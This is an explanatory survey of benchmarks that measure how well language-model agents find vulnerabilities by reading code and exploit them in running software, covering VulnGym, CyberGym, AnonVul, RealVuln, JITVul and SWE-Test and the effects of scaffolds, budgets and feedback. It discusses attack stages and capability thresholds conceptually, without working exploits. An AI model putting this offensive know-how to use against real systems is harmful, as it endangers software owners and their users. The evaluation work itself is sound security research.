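# How well language model agents find vulnerabilities in source code and exploit them in running systems

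## Reading code and attacking a running system

A vulnerability is a flaw in software that lets someone make it do something its owner does not permit. CERT/CC's *Vulnerability*, a reference entry from a US centre that coordinates the disclosure of such flaws, lists possible consequences ranging from access to private data and control of a computer to physical damage and bodily injury. For most of the history of computing, maintainers looking for vulnerabilities to repair and intruders looking for vulnerabilities to exploit worked by hand or with special-purpose tools. Language models can now do a good part of this work, so developers, universities and governments test how well a model finds flaws by reading code and how well it attacks running software.

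In most of these tests, the model works as an agent. It chooses an action, such as opening a file or running a command, reads the result, and chooses the next action until it reports an answer or uses up its allowance. The software that supplies the model's tools, memory and instructions is called the scaffold.

### One missing check

Suppose a clinic lets patients read their medical records on a website. A patient logs in and asks for a record by its number. The program confirms that the login is valid and sends the record. The programmer forgot to check that the record belongs to the person asking, so any patient can read any other patient's file.

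The missing check is the vulnerability. A request that returns a stranger's record is an exploit, meaning an input or program that uses a vulnerability to gain something (here, data). According to the engineering society IEEE, a vulnerability leads to harm only when someone is able to exploit it and has a way to reach it. If the clinic's site accepts connections only from computers inside the building, the flaw still exists but is much harder to exploit.

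Real programmers make this mistake often. Its usual name is missing authorization, and it stood fourth in MITRE's *2025 CWE Top 25 Most Dangerous Software Weaknesses* (2025), up from ninth a year earlier. (MITRE is a US non-profit that keeps a public catalogue of software weaknesses.)

A tester can find the flaw through static analysis, which means examining code without running it, or dynamic analysis, which means running software and observing how it responds. NIST, the US standards agency, makes the same distinction in its glossary entries for *static code analyzer* and *dynamic code analyzer*. A static reviewer reads the clinic's source code and notices that the function that fetches a record never compares the record's owner with the logged-in user. A dynamic tester, who may never see the code, sets up two accounts of her own, logs in with one, requests the other's record and checks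 what the system returns.

Both static and dynamic tools struggle to find missing authorization checks. According to MITRE's *CWE-862*, static tools recognise common authorization libraries but have trouble with custom schemes, and they may flag functions that are meant to be public. Dynamic tools may find every interface that can be used without authorization, but a person must then work out which of them violate the business's rules. For example, a clinic's records need an authorization check but its opening hours don't, and a tool can't distinguish them without information about what a clinic does. A language model can read the documentation and comments along with the code, so it might be able to make some of these distinctions.

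### From a suspected flaw to harm

Yan's *Patterns for Building Cybersecurity Evals* divides an attack into four levels: finding the vulnerability, reproducing it, exploiting it, and achieving an attacker's goal. Each level involves a different kind of work.

To find a flaw, an agent must understand both what the code does and what it should do. The agent then identifies a line as wrong and gives a reason. It may be mistaken, and reading more of the code will not always reveal the mistake.

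To show that the flaw can be triggered, the agent needs an input that takes the program from its entry point to the faulty line and satisfies every condition on the way. Such an input is called a proof of concept, and often it only makes the program crash. *CyberGym* (Wang, Shi and colleagues, 2026) cites an estimate that human experts need about five hours to reproduce a known vulnerability from a public report.

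Crashing a program does little for an attacker beyond stopping it. To use the crashing input to take control, the attacker needs detailed knowledge of how that particular build behaves while it runs and of the defences in the program and the operating system. The most serious outcome is arbitrary code execution, in which the target runs instructions the attacker chooses.

Attackers seldom want access to only one machine. An attacker who wants a company's customer database has to find out which other machines exist, which accounts give access to them and where the data is stored, and has to follow a plan over many steps. Evaluators test this on simulated networks called cyber ranges. A good result on a range may not cover the earlier stages of an attack. When AISI, the UK government's AI Security Institute, interpreted one model's success on a range, it limited its conclusion to small, weakly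 defended systems where the attacker already has access to the network.

The amount of work between stages depends on the flaw. At the clinic, a single request triggers the flaw and returns the data, so an agent that spots the missing check is nearly done. With flaws in how a program handles memory, getting from a crash to control of the program can take a lot of work, and an agent that causes the crash may get no further. A single pass-or-fail score at the end doesn't show how far the agent got. Yan points out that a model that scores zero for code execution may have found and reproduced the vulnerability, or may never have found it.

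### Three questions to ask of any test

Published tests differ so much in design that a score means little until one knows three things:

- What does the agent get at the start: source code, a hint about the flaw, the patch that repaired it, or only a network address?
- Can it run anything?
- What counts as success?

Even within one benchmark, agents can start with very different amounts of information. Wang and colleagues collected 1,507 past vulnerabilities from 188 software projects and defined four levels of help. At the hardest level, the agent gets only the source code. The second level adds a text description of the flaw, the third adds a trace of where the program crashed, and the easiest adds the patch and the repaired code. The hardest level resembles the search for a zero-day, a flaw that the maintainers do not yet know about, while the easiest resembles an attack on users who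 have not yet installed the patch for a known vulnerability.

Identifying details such as a product's name can raise a model's success rate. For *Discovery or Memorization?*, Yang, Xu and colleagues (2026) built AnonVul, a benchmark of 132 real flaws in which software breaks its own rules about who may do what. They removed product names, version numbers and other identifying details. When they restored these details for 20 of the flaws, the success rate rose from 21.25% to 40.83%. Presumably some of this software, or the published reports about it, was in the models' training data.

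Definitions of success also vary widely. Ji, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *VulnGym*, count a hit if the agent identifies both where an attack enters the code and where it takes effect, each to within five lines of the reference answer. Wang and colleagues require an input that crashes the program before the patch but not after it. Yang and colleagues put hidden monitors in the application to record whether the forbidden event happened.

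All of these rules have gaps. A line match does not prove that anyone could trigger the flaw. Counting only crashes tied to one patch gives no credit for finding a different, equally genuine flaw. Shi, Lin and colleagues (2026) raise this objection to CyberGym in *SWE-Test*. Wang and colleagues examined the other crashes and found ten previously unknown vulnerabilities among them, but these do not count toward the score. *SWE-Test* instead requires an input that makes a program take a particular branch in its code. This makes grading exact, but reaching a branch falls short of finding a flaw, and Shi and colleagues describe their measure as a proxy.

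### Why "static" and "dynamic" are not two clean boxes

Few tests involve only reading code or only attacking a running system. VulnGym comes close to pure static analysis, since Ji and colleagues restrict the agent to commands that search and display files. But the agent also receives the title and description of the published advisory, so it is tracing a flaw that has already been announced. *ExploitBench* (2026) focuses on attacking. It uses real flaws in V8, the JavaScript engine of Google's Chrome browser, and measures how far an agent gets towards control. But it also provides the full source code and builds that the agent may modify to study them, so an agent could spend most of the test reading code.

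| Test | What the agent gets | Can it run anything? | What counts as success |
|---|---|---|---|
| VulnGym, Ji and colleagues | Source code, title and description of the advisory | No | Entry point and point of effect, each within five lines |
| SWE-Test with a fixed target, Shi and colleagues | Source code and a target branch | One mode offers no feedback; in the other, a checker reports how close an input came | The input makes the program take the branch |
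| CyberGym, main task, Wang and colleagues | Source code, description of the flaw, a runnable program | Yes | A crash before the patch and none after it |
| AnonVul, black box, Yang and colleagues | A running application and a user account | Yes, through the application | A hidden monitor registers the forbidden effect |
| AnonVul, grey box, Yang and colleagues | The same, plus read-only source code | Yes, through the application | The same |
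| *ExploitBench* | Source code, the patch, several builds | Yes | Five levels, from reaching the faulty code to arbitrary code execution |

The two AnonVul rows allow a fair comparison because they differ only in whether the agents had the source code. Yang and colleagues gave six agents one attempt at each of the 132 flaws in each setting, with a limit of 20 minutes and $5. The agents succeeded in 11.11% of attempts (88 of 792) with the running application alone, and in 18.06% (143 of 792) when they also had the source code. All six did better with the source, so reading code helps an attacker, but the experiment does not show how well the same agents would have done by reading alone.

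A difference between scores on two benchmarks does not by itself show a gap in ability. The best agent on VulnGym's hard cases scored 22.58%, and the best on AnonVul, with both settings combined, scored 23.11%. In the CyberGym paper, the top score was 22.0%, from OpenAI's GPT-5. These scores are almost the same, but VulnGym counts correctly named lines for announced flaws, AnonVul counts broken rules in disguised web software, and CyberGym counts crashes in programs whose flaw the agent had read about. The scores therefore don't show that agents are equally good at all three tasks, and scores of 20% and 60% would not have been enough to show a gap.

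### Scaffolds, attempts and budgets

A score measures a model and its scaffold together, as Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* makes explicit. Changing the scaffold can reverse a ranking. With the OpenHands scaffold, DeepSeek-V4-Flash found seven of VulnGym's 31 hard advisories and GLM-5.2 found two; with Claude Code, DeepSeek-V4-Flash found three and GLM-5.2 found four. These counts are small, so a few lucky runs could account for some of the reversal. Shi and colleagues also saw large scaffold effects, and they raised one model's pass rate from 25.0% to 38.3% just by changing its reasoning effort, which sets how much the model deliberates, from low to high. They conclude that any comparison of models should hold the scaffold and reasoning effort fixed. CAISI, the AI testing centre at NIST, similarly advises benchmark designers to standardise what agents are allowed to use.

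Results also depend on the number of attempts, since an agent that fails a task once may succeed on the next try. If each independent attempt succeeds with probability *p*, the chance of at least one success in *k* attempts is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*k*, and the chance that all *k* succeed is *p*^*k*. Anthropic calls these pass@*k* and pass^*k*. For *p* = 0.75 and three attempts, they are 98% and 42%. Pass@*k* matters for an intruder who can retry unnoticed, since one success is enough, while pass^*k* matters for a maintainer who relies on an agent to check every release.

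*ExploitBench* reports the best of three attempts on each flaw, while AnonVul reports a single attempt, and no formula converts one kind of score into the other. A model that averages 10% on single attempts may succeed one time in ten on every task, in which case three attempts would raise its score to about 27%. Or it may always succeed on one task in ten and never on the others, in which case three attempts would leave its score at 10%.

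Evaluators cap how long an agent may work, often with a token budget. Tokens are the fragments of text that a model reads and writes, so the budget limits its total reading, reasoning and output. AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*, from March 2026, found that agents solved about 8% of the institute's tasks only when the budget rose from 10 million to 50 million tokens. A run at the higher limit cost around $10 on average, which a serious attacker could easily afford. AISI's later *More compute, more capability* estimated the length of task, in human working time, that the best models complete with 80% reliability. The estimate rose from roughly two hours to 14 hours when the budget rose from 2.5 million to 50 million tokens.

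Testing a model with a low token budget can therefore make it look safer than it is. This matters because AI developers' own safety frameworks require stronger protections once a model reaches a capability threshold, a set level of dangerous ability. AISI warns that a model with a 5% success rate at 2 million tokens might reach 30% at 50 million, enough to cross such a threshold.

More budget does not always help. Yang and colleagues gave eight agents extra time and money on ten difficult flaws in both settings, and got eight successes from 160 attempts. AISI observes that extra computation helps most where an agent can check its own work, which may explain this result. An agent can easily recognize a crash, but a reply containing a record the program should have withheld looks like any other successful reply. Yang and colleagues also list 21 of the 160 attempts as blocked, including all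 20 by GPT-6 Astra, so the experiment did not measure that model's ability.

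## VulnGym and RealVuln: finding flaws by reading whole code repositories

A reviewer who checks software for flaws rarely knows where to look. A project's code is stored in a repository, which can hold thousands of files, and a flaw may be in a few lines of one of them. Many older tests required no search, because the model only had to judge whether a single function was vulnerable. Newer tests give an agent the whole repository and count how many known flaws it finds.

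### Building the list of known flaws

To score such a test, evaluators need code whose flaws they already know. For VulnGym, Ji and colleagues started with 3,632 high-severity advisories (public notices that warn users about a flaw) from the code-hosting site GitHub. They kept only those published between November 2025 and April 2026, to reduce the chance that a model had been trained on the answers. They also limited the set to projects with more than 10,000 stars, which are users' bookmarks and a rough measure of popularity. After they dropped advisories if they could not reliably recover the vulnerable version of the code, 184 remained, from 23 repositories.

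Each entry records where outside input enters the code (the entry point), where the flaw takes effect (the critical operation) and the steps between the two (the trace). Attackers can often reach the same flaw by several routes, so the 184 advisories produced 408 entries. Two reviewers checked every entry independently, and a third settled disagreements. Agreement between the two reviewers, measured by Cohen's kappa, was 0.87, where 0 is the level expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement.

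A program can then score the agent's findings. VulnGym measures recall, the share of real flaws that a reviewer finds, in two ways. Entry recall is the share of entries for which the agent met the five-line rule at both ends. Advisory recall is the share of advisories for which it did so at least once.

Business-logic flaws make up 71.2% of the advisories, according to Ji and colleagues' project page. Each line of code may be sound by itself, but the program breaks a rule of the organisation that uses it, as when the clinic's website shows one patient another's record. The largest groups are faulty authorization logic (31 advisories) and missing authorization (23). Another 20 concern software that is built around a language model and fails to limit what the model can do. *VulnGym and the Business-Logic Blindspot* (2026), a commentary on the benchmark, argues that most scanners and coding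 agents default to matching code against known patterns of weakness, which helps little when a rule is specific to one project. Confirming such a flaw also takes more work because, as Yang and colleagues note, the tester has to check effects across users, objects and states.

Business-logic flaws make up a larger share of VulnGym (71%) than of advisories in general. *AI Era Vulnerability Benchmark Revamp*, by Tencent Technical Engineering, part of the company that produced the benchmark, reports a share of 31% in the original 3,632 advisories. Among projects with at least 10,000 stars, the share rose from 26% in 2025 to 40% in the first four months of 2026, and it reached 47% in April. Selecting recent advisories from popular projects therefore explains only part of VulnGym's 71%. Because the benchmark covers just 23 repositories, a few projects with many business-logic advisories could account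 for much of the rest.

### How many flaws agents find

Ji and colleagues graded difficulty by the length of the trace and called an advisory hard if its trace had nine or more steps. They ran three recent open-weight models (models that anyone can download), each in three scaffolds, on the 31 hard advisories. The table shows how many of these advisories the models found.

| Scaffold | DeepSeek-V4-Flash | GLM-5.2 | MiniMax-M3 |
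|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | 3 | 4 | 4 |
| OpenHands | 7 | 2 | 5 |
| MiniSWE | 5 | 5 | 5 |

The best agent found seven of the 31 advisories and seven of their 46 entries, an entry recall of 15.22%. The two counts are equal in all nine combinations, so no agent found a second route to a flaw it had located. A maintainer who closed only the reported route might leave another open.

The researchers also tested four sizes of an older model, Qwen3.5, in Claude Code. Only the largest, with 27 billion parameters, found any hard advisories. It found four, as many as GLM-5.2 and MiniMax-M3 found in the same scaffold. The 9-billion-parameter version found 6.36% of the easy advisories. The three stronger models ran only on hard cases, so their scores cover about a sixth of the benchmark.

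These scores are low for agents that had already read the advisory's title and description. One difficulty is tracing a flaw back to where an attacker's input enters the code. When Ji and colleagues gave the agents the entry point, the best result was locating 30.23% of the critical operations, compared with only 18.60% of the entry points when the agents were given the critical operation. Other failures had little to do with understanding code. In 39 failures the agent submitted no usable finding, and 18 of those came from GLM-5.2 in OpenHands.

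The agents probably also lose some deserved credit because of the five-line rule. A missing check has no line of its own, and a programmer could often have put it in any of several places. In 29.7% of the failures, the agent placed at least one of the two locations in the right file but neither on the right line. In some of these cases, the agent may have diagnosed the flaw correctly but given the wrong line.

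Agents did much better in *LLM-based Vulnerability Detection at Project Scale* (Li, Jiang and colleagues, 2026). The study first appeared in January 2026, and the researchers have since updated it with newer models. They assembled 265 known vulnerabilities in C, C++ and Java projects and ran two general coding agents, OpenAI's Codex with GPT-5.4 and Anthropic's Claude Code with Claude Sonnet 4.6. In C and C++ code, Codex found 60% of the flaws and Claude Code found 59%. In Java code, Codex found 64% and Claude Code found 82%. Three conventional static analysers, CodeQL, Semgrep and SpotBugs, each found less than 15% of the Java flaws.

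Several differences could explain the gap between these results and VulnGym's. Li and colleagues told the agents which type of flaw to look for, and the eight types they used are well known and look broadly alike from one project to the next. Failing to release memory is one example. They also used stronger models. Their agents could not search the internet but kept their other tools and could run commands, whereas VulnGym's agents could only read code.

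Large projects often have their own functions for reserving and releasing memory, and an agent that doesn't recognise them can't tell when a release is missing. When Li and colleagues supplied a list of these functions, recall on memory leaks rose from 68% to 90% for Codex, from 80% to 96% for Claude Code and from 6% to 56% for CodeQL. Codex and Claude Code also tended to miss flaws in larger files. In one case, neither identified the relevant function in a file of more than 17,000 lines.

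The newest models in any of these studies date from June 2026, and neither VulnGym nor the project-scale study includes the strongest models of late 2026. Current models would probably score higher, but nobody has published how much higher on these tests.

### Counting false alarms

Ji and colleagues do not count false alarms in VulnGym's main task, so an agent could get perfect recall by reporting every line in a repository, even though its report would be useless. A fair test also needs to measure precision, the share of reported flaws that are real.

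*RealVuln* (Pellew and Raza, 2026) measured both for 15 scanners on the same code. Three were rule-based tools, which match code against patterns written by experts. Ten were general-purpose language models working as agents, all with the same instructions. The other two were systems designed for security review. The code came from 26 small Python applications with deliberate flaws, made for teaching and competitions.

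The benchmark contains 676 vulnerabilities and 120 traps, all labelled by hand. A trap is code that looks dangerous but is safe. In one, a login function passes the user's input to a database library. This looks like an injection flaw, but the library automatically makes the input harmless. To count as correct, a report had to name the right file, an acceptable type of flaw and a line within ten lines of the labelled ones. The language-model agents received no descriptions of the flaws. They could use a command line, so they were not strictly limited to reading the code.

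| Kind of scanner | Scanner | Recall | Precision | False alarms per 100 reports |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rule-based | Semgrep | 17.5% | 20.5% | 80 |
| Rule-based | Snyk Code | 16.7% | 28.2% | 72 |
| Rule-based | SonarQube | 6.5% | 61.1% | 39 |
| General-purpose model | Claude Sonnet 4.6 (highest recall of the ten) | 49.8% | 78.5% | 22 |
| General-purpose model | Grok 4.20 Reasoning (highest precision) | 26.3% | 92.7% | 7 |
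| General-purpose model | Grok 3 (lowest recall) | 19.7% | 83.7% | 16 |
| Built for security | Kolega.Dev | 80.9% | 38.8% | 61 |
| Built for security | SecLab Taskflow Agent | 7.7% | 60.5% | 40 |

All ten general-purpose models had higher recall and precision than all three rule-based tools. The advantage was large even on types of flaw that rule-based tools have targeted for years. For SQL injection, in which a user's input changes a database query, recall was 95% for the language models and 32% for the rule-based tools.

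The two security systems performed too differently to treat easily as a group. Kolega.Dev found four in five flaws, but most of its reports were wrong. GitHub's open-source SecLab agent, which ran on GPT-5.4, examines only three to five categories of threat in each project, so it missed nearly everything else.

Which scanner comes first depends on how one weighs a missed flaw against a false alarm. With precision *P* and recall *R*, the usual combined score is

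F_β = (1 + β²)*PR* / (β²*P* + *R*),

where β = 1 weights the two equally and a higher β favours recall. Pellew and Raza chose β = 3 as their main measure, which weights recall nine times as heavily. On that measure Kolega.Dev leads with 73.0 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 follows with 51.7. With equal weights, Sonnet leads with 60.9 and Kolega.Dev is sixth with 52.4. The authors develop and sell Kolega.Dev, which they disclose, and they have published their labels, raw outputs and scoring code so that others can check the result.

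Favouring recall is defensible, since an attacker needs only one flaw that the reviewer missed. But the paper also claims that specialised systems rank above general-purpose models, and those above rule-based tools, under every weighting. Its table contradicts this. Five general-purpose models beat Kolega.Dev when the weights are equal, and the SecLab agent ranks below Semgrep and Snyk Code under all three reported weightings.

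Some models did not finish all 26 applications, and every flaw in an unfinished application counted as missed. Claude Opus 4.6 finished only 19, so its recall of 45.6% understates how well it did on the code it reviewed. The applications have also been public for years, and Pellew and Raza think some were probably in the models' training data, which may have raised recall.

### Telling a flaw from its repair

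A repaired version of vulnerable code is an especially hard trap, because the two may differ by only a line or two. *Benchmarking LLMs and LLM-based Agents in Practical Vulnerability Detection for Code Repositories* (Yildiz, Teo and colleagues, 2025) used such pairs in a test called JITVul. The test covered 879 known vulnerabilities of 91 types and paired each vulnerable function with its repaired version, for a total of 1,758 samples. The model had to label each sample vulnerable or safe. Some set-ups showed it only the function, while an agent set-up also let it look up functions that called that function or were called by it.

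The researchers counted a pair as correct only if the model labelled both versions correctly. Flipping a coin for each version would get 25% of the pairs right. The best agent got 20.17%, and GPT-4o, given only the function and no further guidance, got 1.02%. GPT-4o still had an F₁ score (the combined score with β = 1) of 66%, because it labelled almost every version vulnerable. Labelling every version vulnerable would give 100% recall and 50% precision on this set, for an F₁ of 67%.

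The most common error was to call both versions vulnerable. The agents did this for roughly 35% to 50% of pairs, and the models without tools for 40% to 95%. Yildiz and colleagues found that models often failed to identify the cause of the flaw in the vulnerable version, then treated the safeguard added in the repaired version as a reason for suspicion. The agents' effort was also inconsistent. One agent based on GPT-4o-mini looked up other functions an average of 5.85 times for a vulnerable version and 1.79 times for the repaired one.

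GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini date from 2024, so these numbers do not describe current models. The pairing is still useful because it shows when a model has learned what risky code looks like but does not work out whether the specific code it is given is safe.

### Why rare flaws make most reports wrong

Half the samples in JITVul are vulnerable, and RealVuln's applications contain about one flaw per 30 lines. Flaws are far rarer in working software, so more of the same tool's reports would be false alarms there.

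Suppose a project has 1,000 functions, of which 10 are vulnerable. A reviewer finds 8 of the 10 and wrongly flags 5% of the other 990, or about 50 functions. Of her roughly 58 reports, 8 are right, which is a precision of 14%. If 500 of the 1,000 functions were vulnerable, the same reviewer, with the same skill, would find 400 and wrongly flag 25, and her precision would be 94%.

In general, if a share *p* of functions is vulnerable and the reviewer flags a share *r* of the vulnerable ones and a share *f* of the safe ones, then

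precision = *pr* / (*pr* + (1 − *p*)*f*).

When *p* is small, precision depends mostly on *f*. The reviewer would have to cut her rate of wrong flags from 5% to about 0.8% for half of her reports on the first project to be right. Finding all 10 flaws instead of 8 would raise her precision only from 14% to 17%. The high precision of the general-purpose models on RealVuln therefore does not show how many of their reports on ordinary software would be right.

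### False alarms in working software

Li and colleagues tested this on recent versions of 24 open-source projects or parts of projects, including parts of the Linux kernel, the text editor Vim and the automation server Jenkins. No list of flaws existed for these versions, so the researchers sampled 6,442 warnings from all the tools and used Codex to label each as right or wrong. They checked 621 of the labels by hand and agreed with 94% of them.

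Most tools did badly. Of CodeQL's sampled warnings, 86% were false on the C and C++ projects and 77% on the Java projects. Language-model systems that follow a fixed security-review procedure were often worse. For one of them, IRIS, 98% of warnings were false with its original model, GPT-4, and 79% with GPT-5.4.

Of the two general agents, Claude Code reported 131 flaws across the 24 projects, of which 28 were real, and Codex reported 44, of which 35 were real. Claude Code made more tool calls in total, but Codex made more per reported flaw (32, compared with 21 for Claude Code). Li and colleagues conclude that Claude Code tended to report suspicious code before fully checking it. Since the two agents ran on different models, the experiment doesn't show whether the model or the scaffold caused the difference.

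Codex was in effect grading its own work, which could have biased the labels in its favour. But the hand-checked sample included up to five right and five wrong labels for each tool on each repository, and Codex issued so few warnings that this would cover most of them. An overall bias large enough to explain the gap seems unlikely.

The researchers also sorted 5,896 false alarms by cause. Codex again did most of the labelling, and people checked a sample. In 63% of cases the tool had mistaken a harmless point in the program for one relevant to security. In 15% it had not followed the data far enough through other functions and files, and in 9% it had overlooked a safeguard. IRIS with GPT-4 produced almost a third of the false alarms, so the overall percentages partly reflect the weaknesses of one system. Claude Code's 103 false alarms were more evenly spread. Of these, 42% came from misjudging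 a harmless point, 19% from not following the data far enough, 18% from overlooking a safeguard and 15% from relying on a path the program could never take.

Some of the largest groups of warnings arose from a project's own conventions. CodeQL issued 6,345 warnings about possible use of an empty memory reference in gpac, a multimedia project. In 4,827 of these cases, the functions never return an empty reference when programmers use them as the project intends, so the programmers had left out an unnecessary check. Claude Code made a similar mistake in a different project when it reported that a function failed to release memory, because the calling function released it.

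Each false alarm takes up a maintainer's time. Running the agents is fairly cheap, at an average of $5.38 per project for Codex and $9.67 for Claude Code. For Claude Code, that works out to about $8 per real flaw, but someone also has to read and reject nearly four wrong reports for each real one.

### Real flaws that are missing from the list

Any benchmark that scores agents against a list of known flaws counts a genuine but unlisted flaw as a false alarm. Li and colleagues acknowledge this limitation in their set of 265 known vulnerabilities, and there is good evidence that unlisted flaws exist. Besides the ten unknown vulnerabilities already mentioned, Wang and colleagues found that agents had exposed 17 incomplete patches. Anthropic's model Claude Mythos Preview has since found flaws in deployed software that the maintainers did not know about.

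The project-scale study by Li and colleagues gives some idea of how much this matters, because they scored the same two agents against a list for one set of projects and by individual judgement for another.

| Agent and language | Share of warnings right, by the list | Share right, by individual judgement |
|---|---|---|
| Codex, C and C++ | 40% | 91% |
| Codex, Java | 52% | 68% |
| Claude Code, C and C++ | 27% | 26% |
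| Claude Code, Java | 33% | 18% |

The projects differ, so this is not a controlled comparison. But if most of the apparent false alarms were real but unlisted flaws, both agents should have done much better when someone judged each warning individually, and only Codex did. The objection may well apply to an agent that checks its findings carefully, but it can't explain Claude Code's false alarms, which were just as common under individual review.

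Evaluators can also design tests that depend less on a complete list of flaws. They can use small programs, such as RealVuln's applications, which average under 800 lines, so that a person can realistically try to label everything. They can also include traps, because a report that safe code is vulnerable is wrong no matter what else the project contains. RealVuln's published precision does not fully benefit from its traps, because it also counts as false any report that matches nothing on the list. JITVul's pairs of vulnerable and repaired functions help in a similar way, though a repaired function could still contain a second, unnoticed flaw.

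Incomplete lists also affect recall, and judging each warning individually does not solve that problem. If a project has 20 flaws and the list contains 10, an agent that finds 8 of the listed ones has a measured recall of 80%, but its true recall could be anywhere from 40% to 90%. Earlier reviewers and tools found the listed flaws, so those flaws may be easier to find than the rest. Running the program can often show whether a reported flaw is real.

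## SWE-Test: the same targets with and without feedback from running the program

An agent that can run a program can test its guesses as it works. To measure how much this helps, evaluators have to give the same agent the same tasks twice and change only whether it sees what the program does with its inputs. Among public benchmarks, SWE-Test, by Shi and colleagues, comes closest to this comparison.

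In SWE-Test's main tasks, the agent must write an input that makes a program take a particular branch, one of the paths it can follow depending on some condition. SWE-Test chose these branches by running a fuzzer, a tool that feeds a program huge numbers of altered inputs, and recording when an input reached a branch that no earlier input had reached. Each task therefore has a known solution, which the agent never sees. The 60 tasks come from 16 C and C++ programs, including the encryption library OpenSSL and the PHP language.

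In one mode, the agent gets the source code and the location of the branch but no feedback on its input. In the other, it can also submit candidate inputs to a checker that scores each one. A score of 2 means the program took the branch. A score of 1 means the program reached the function that contains the branch but did not take it. A lower score means the program never reached that function, with partial credit for getting part of the way there. The agent has 24 hours per task in both modes.

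The checker gives the agent one number and no error messages, which is much less than a tester could learn by running the program herself. But that number is on the same scale used for the final grade, and nobody looking for unknown flaws has such a guide. The benchmark could therefore understate or overstate how much running a program helps in practice.

### Feedback nearly doubled the pass rate

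Shi and colleagues ran seven models in the Claude Code scaffold, with one trial per task in each mode, for a total of 420 trials without feedback and 420 with it.

| | Without feedback | With feedback |
|---|---|---|
| Reached the target function | 62.6% | 75.2% |
| Took the branch, of those that reached the function | 30.8% | 48.4% |
| Took the branch, of all trials | 19.3% | 36.4% |

Most of the gain came from agents taking the branch more often once they had reached the function. The pass rate in the bottom row is the product of the two rates above it. If feedback had only helped agents reach the function, the pass rate would have risen from 19.3% to about 23%, and if it had only helped them take the branch once there, to about 30%.

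As an example of a near miss, suppose a program reads image files and the target branch handles transparent images with exactly 16 colours. Any valid image with a colour table may reach the function. To take the branch, the agent must work out which bytes set the transparency and the number of colours, and change them without making the file invalid. An agent without feedback may get one byte wrong, believe it has finished and stop. The researchers saw this behaviour in their logs. With feedback, the agent can tell from a score of 1 that it has reached the right function but still has a condition to satisfy.

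Shi and colleagues conclude that inferring such constraints is the main bottleneck, ahead of navigating the code. With feedback, 163 failures occurred inside the target function and 104 before it. Without feedback, the counts were closer, at 182 and 157, and three of the seven models failed more often before reaching the function than inside it. Where trials failed also varied with the software. On tasks from an SQL parser, 82% of trials with feedback never reached the function, while on HarfBuzz, a library that arranges text for display, 77% reached it and then failed. Many of the 60 tasks come from a few kinds of software, so a different selection could change the overall result.

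The benefit also depends on the scaffold. In Terminus 2, a general-purpose scaffold, the mean pass rate rose only from 3.2% to 7.2%, and GLM-5.1 passed 1.7% of tasks in both modes. More queries to the checker did not guarantee better results. Kimi-K2.6 queried it a median of 25.5 times per task in Terminus 2 and passed 3.7% of tasks, but in its developer's own scaffold it made four queries and passed 16.7%.

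### Whether stronger models need feedback less

All seven models improved with feedback in Claude Code, but by very different amounts.

| Model | Passes without feedback (of 60) | Passes with feedback (of 60) | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.8-Max | 30 (50.0%) | 33 (55.0%) | 3 |
| GLM-5.2 | 16 (26.7%) | 25 (41.7%) | 9 |
| Kimi-K3 | 15 (25.0%) | 21 (35.0%) | 6 |
| Qwen3.7-Max | 9 (15.0%) | 18 (30.0%) | 9 |
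| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 5 (8.3%) | 21 (35.0%) | 16 |
| Kimi-K2.6 | 5 (8.3%) | 21 (35.0%) | 16 |
| GLM-5.1 | 1 (1.7%) | 14 (23.3%) | 13 |

The models that did best from source code alone gained the least when they could run the program and see the results. Perhaps a strong enough model can infer from the code what a weaker one has to discover by trial and error. If so, a test without feedback would underrate weak models much more than strong ones.

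These data can't show whether Qwen3.8-Max gains less from feedback than average. Its gain is three tasks, with one trial each. Treating the two scores as independent gives a 95% confidence interval of about −13 to +23 percentage points, which includes the average gain of 17 points. Comparing the modes task by task might narrow the interval. Kimi-K3's results also suggest that luck plays a large part. It reached the target function in 42 tasks without feedback but only 31 with it, though extra information should hardly make the function harder to reach.

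Luck can create a pattern like the one in the table, because a model that happens to do well without feedback gets a high starting score and therefore a small gain. Strong models also have fewer tasks left to pass, and those are probably the harder ones. In four of the 16 task families, no model passed any task, even with feedback.

Shi and colleagues varied the reasoning effort of one model, GLM-5.1, and the results suggest the opposite. Without feedback, the model passed 6.7% of tasks at low effort and 18.3% at high effort. Feedback added 18.3 percentage points at low effort and 20.0 at high effort, so the model got better at working from source code and still gained as much from feedback. The experiment covered only this model, whose best score without feedback remained far below Qwen3.8-Max's.

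All seven models come from Chinese developers, so SWE-Test has no results for the leading US models. *Mythos for Offensive Security* (Ziegler, 2026) describes a related comparison by XBOW, a company that tests live websites for security flaws. XBOW used web applications whose flaws were visible in the source code, yet taking away access to the live site hurt performance more than taking away the source code. Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview suffered less from losing the live site than other models did, which fits the idea that models that read code well depend less on feedback. But XBOW sells live-site testing, and it counted a success only when its system found a validated way to act on the flaw, which favours agents that can try things on the site.

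### When running the program adds almost nothing

In software repair, by contrast, Lin, Zhu and colleagues (2026) found in *To Run or Not to Run* that running code made little difference. They gave agents 200 tasks from SWE-bench, a benchmark of real bugs in Python projects. Some agents could run code freely, while others were told not to run tests and lacked the software needed for most of them. Across Claude Code with Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Codex with GPT-5.2, free execution raised the average success rate by 1.25 percentage points, which is not statistically significant. Some agents ignored the instruction, but the result was similar when the researchers blocked test commands for Claude Code on 100 of the tasks (63% success without execution and 67% with it).

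A much weaker open-weight model, Qwen2.5-Coder-32B, solved 10% of the tasks both with and without feedback. This suggests that how much a model needs feedback doesn't depend on its strength alone, since a model this weak should then have gained a good deal.

The kind of feedback probably matters more. On repair tasks, agents mostly chose or wrote their own tests, which often checked the wrong thing. Of the two stronger agents' repairs that failed the official tests, 81% to 100% had passed the agents' own tests, depending on the agent and the set of tasks. This can't happen in SWE-Test, because the checker measures exactly what the grader measures. Security work falls somewhere in between, because crashes are easier to recognise than broken authorization rules.

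### From branches to bugs

Most branches are harmless, but SWE-Test's third mode is closer to a real search for flaws. The agent gets no target and spends 12 hours on each of 11 programs, trying to reach code that 72 hours of fuzzing had missed and looking for bugs along the way. A tool lists the branches that no input has reached yet.

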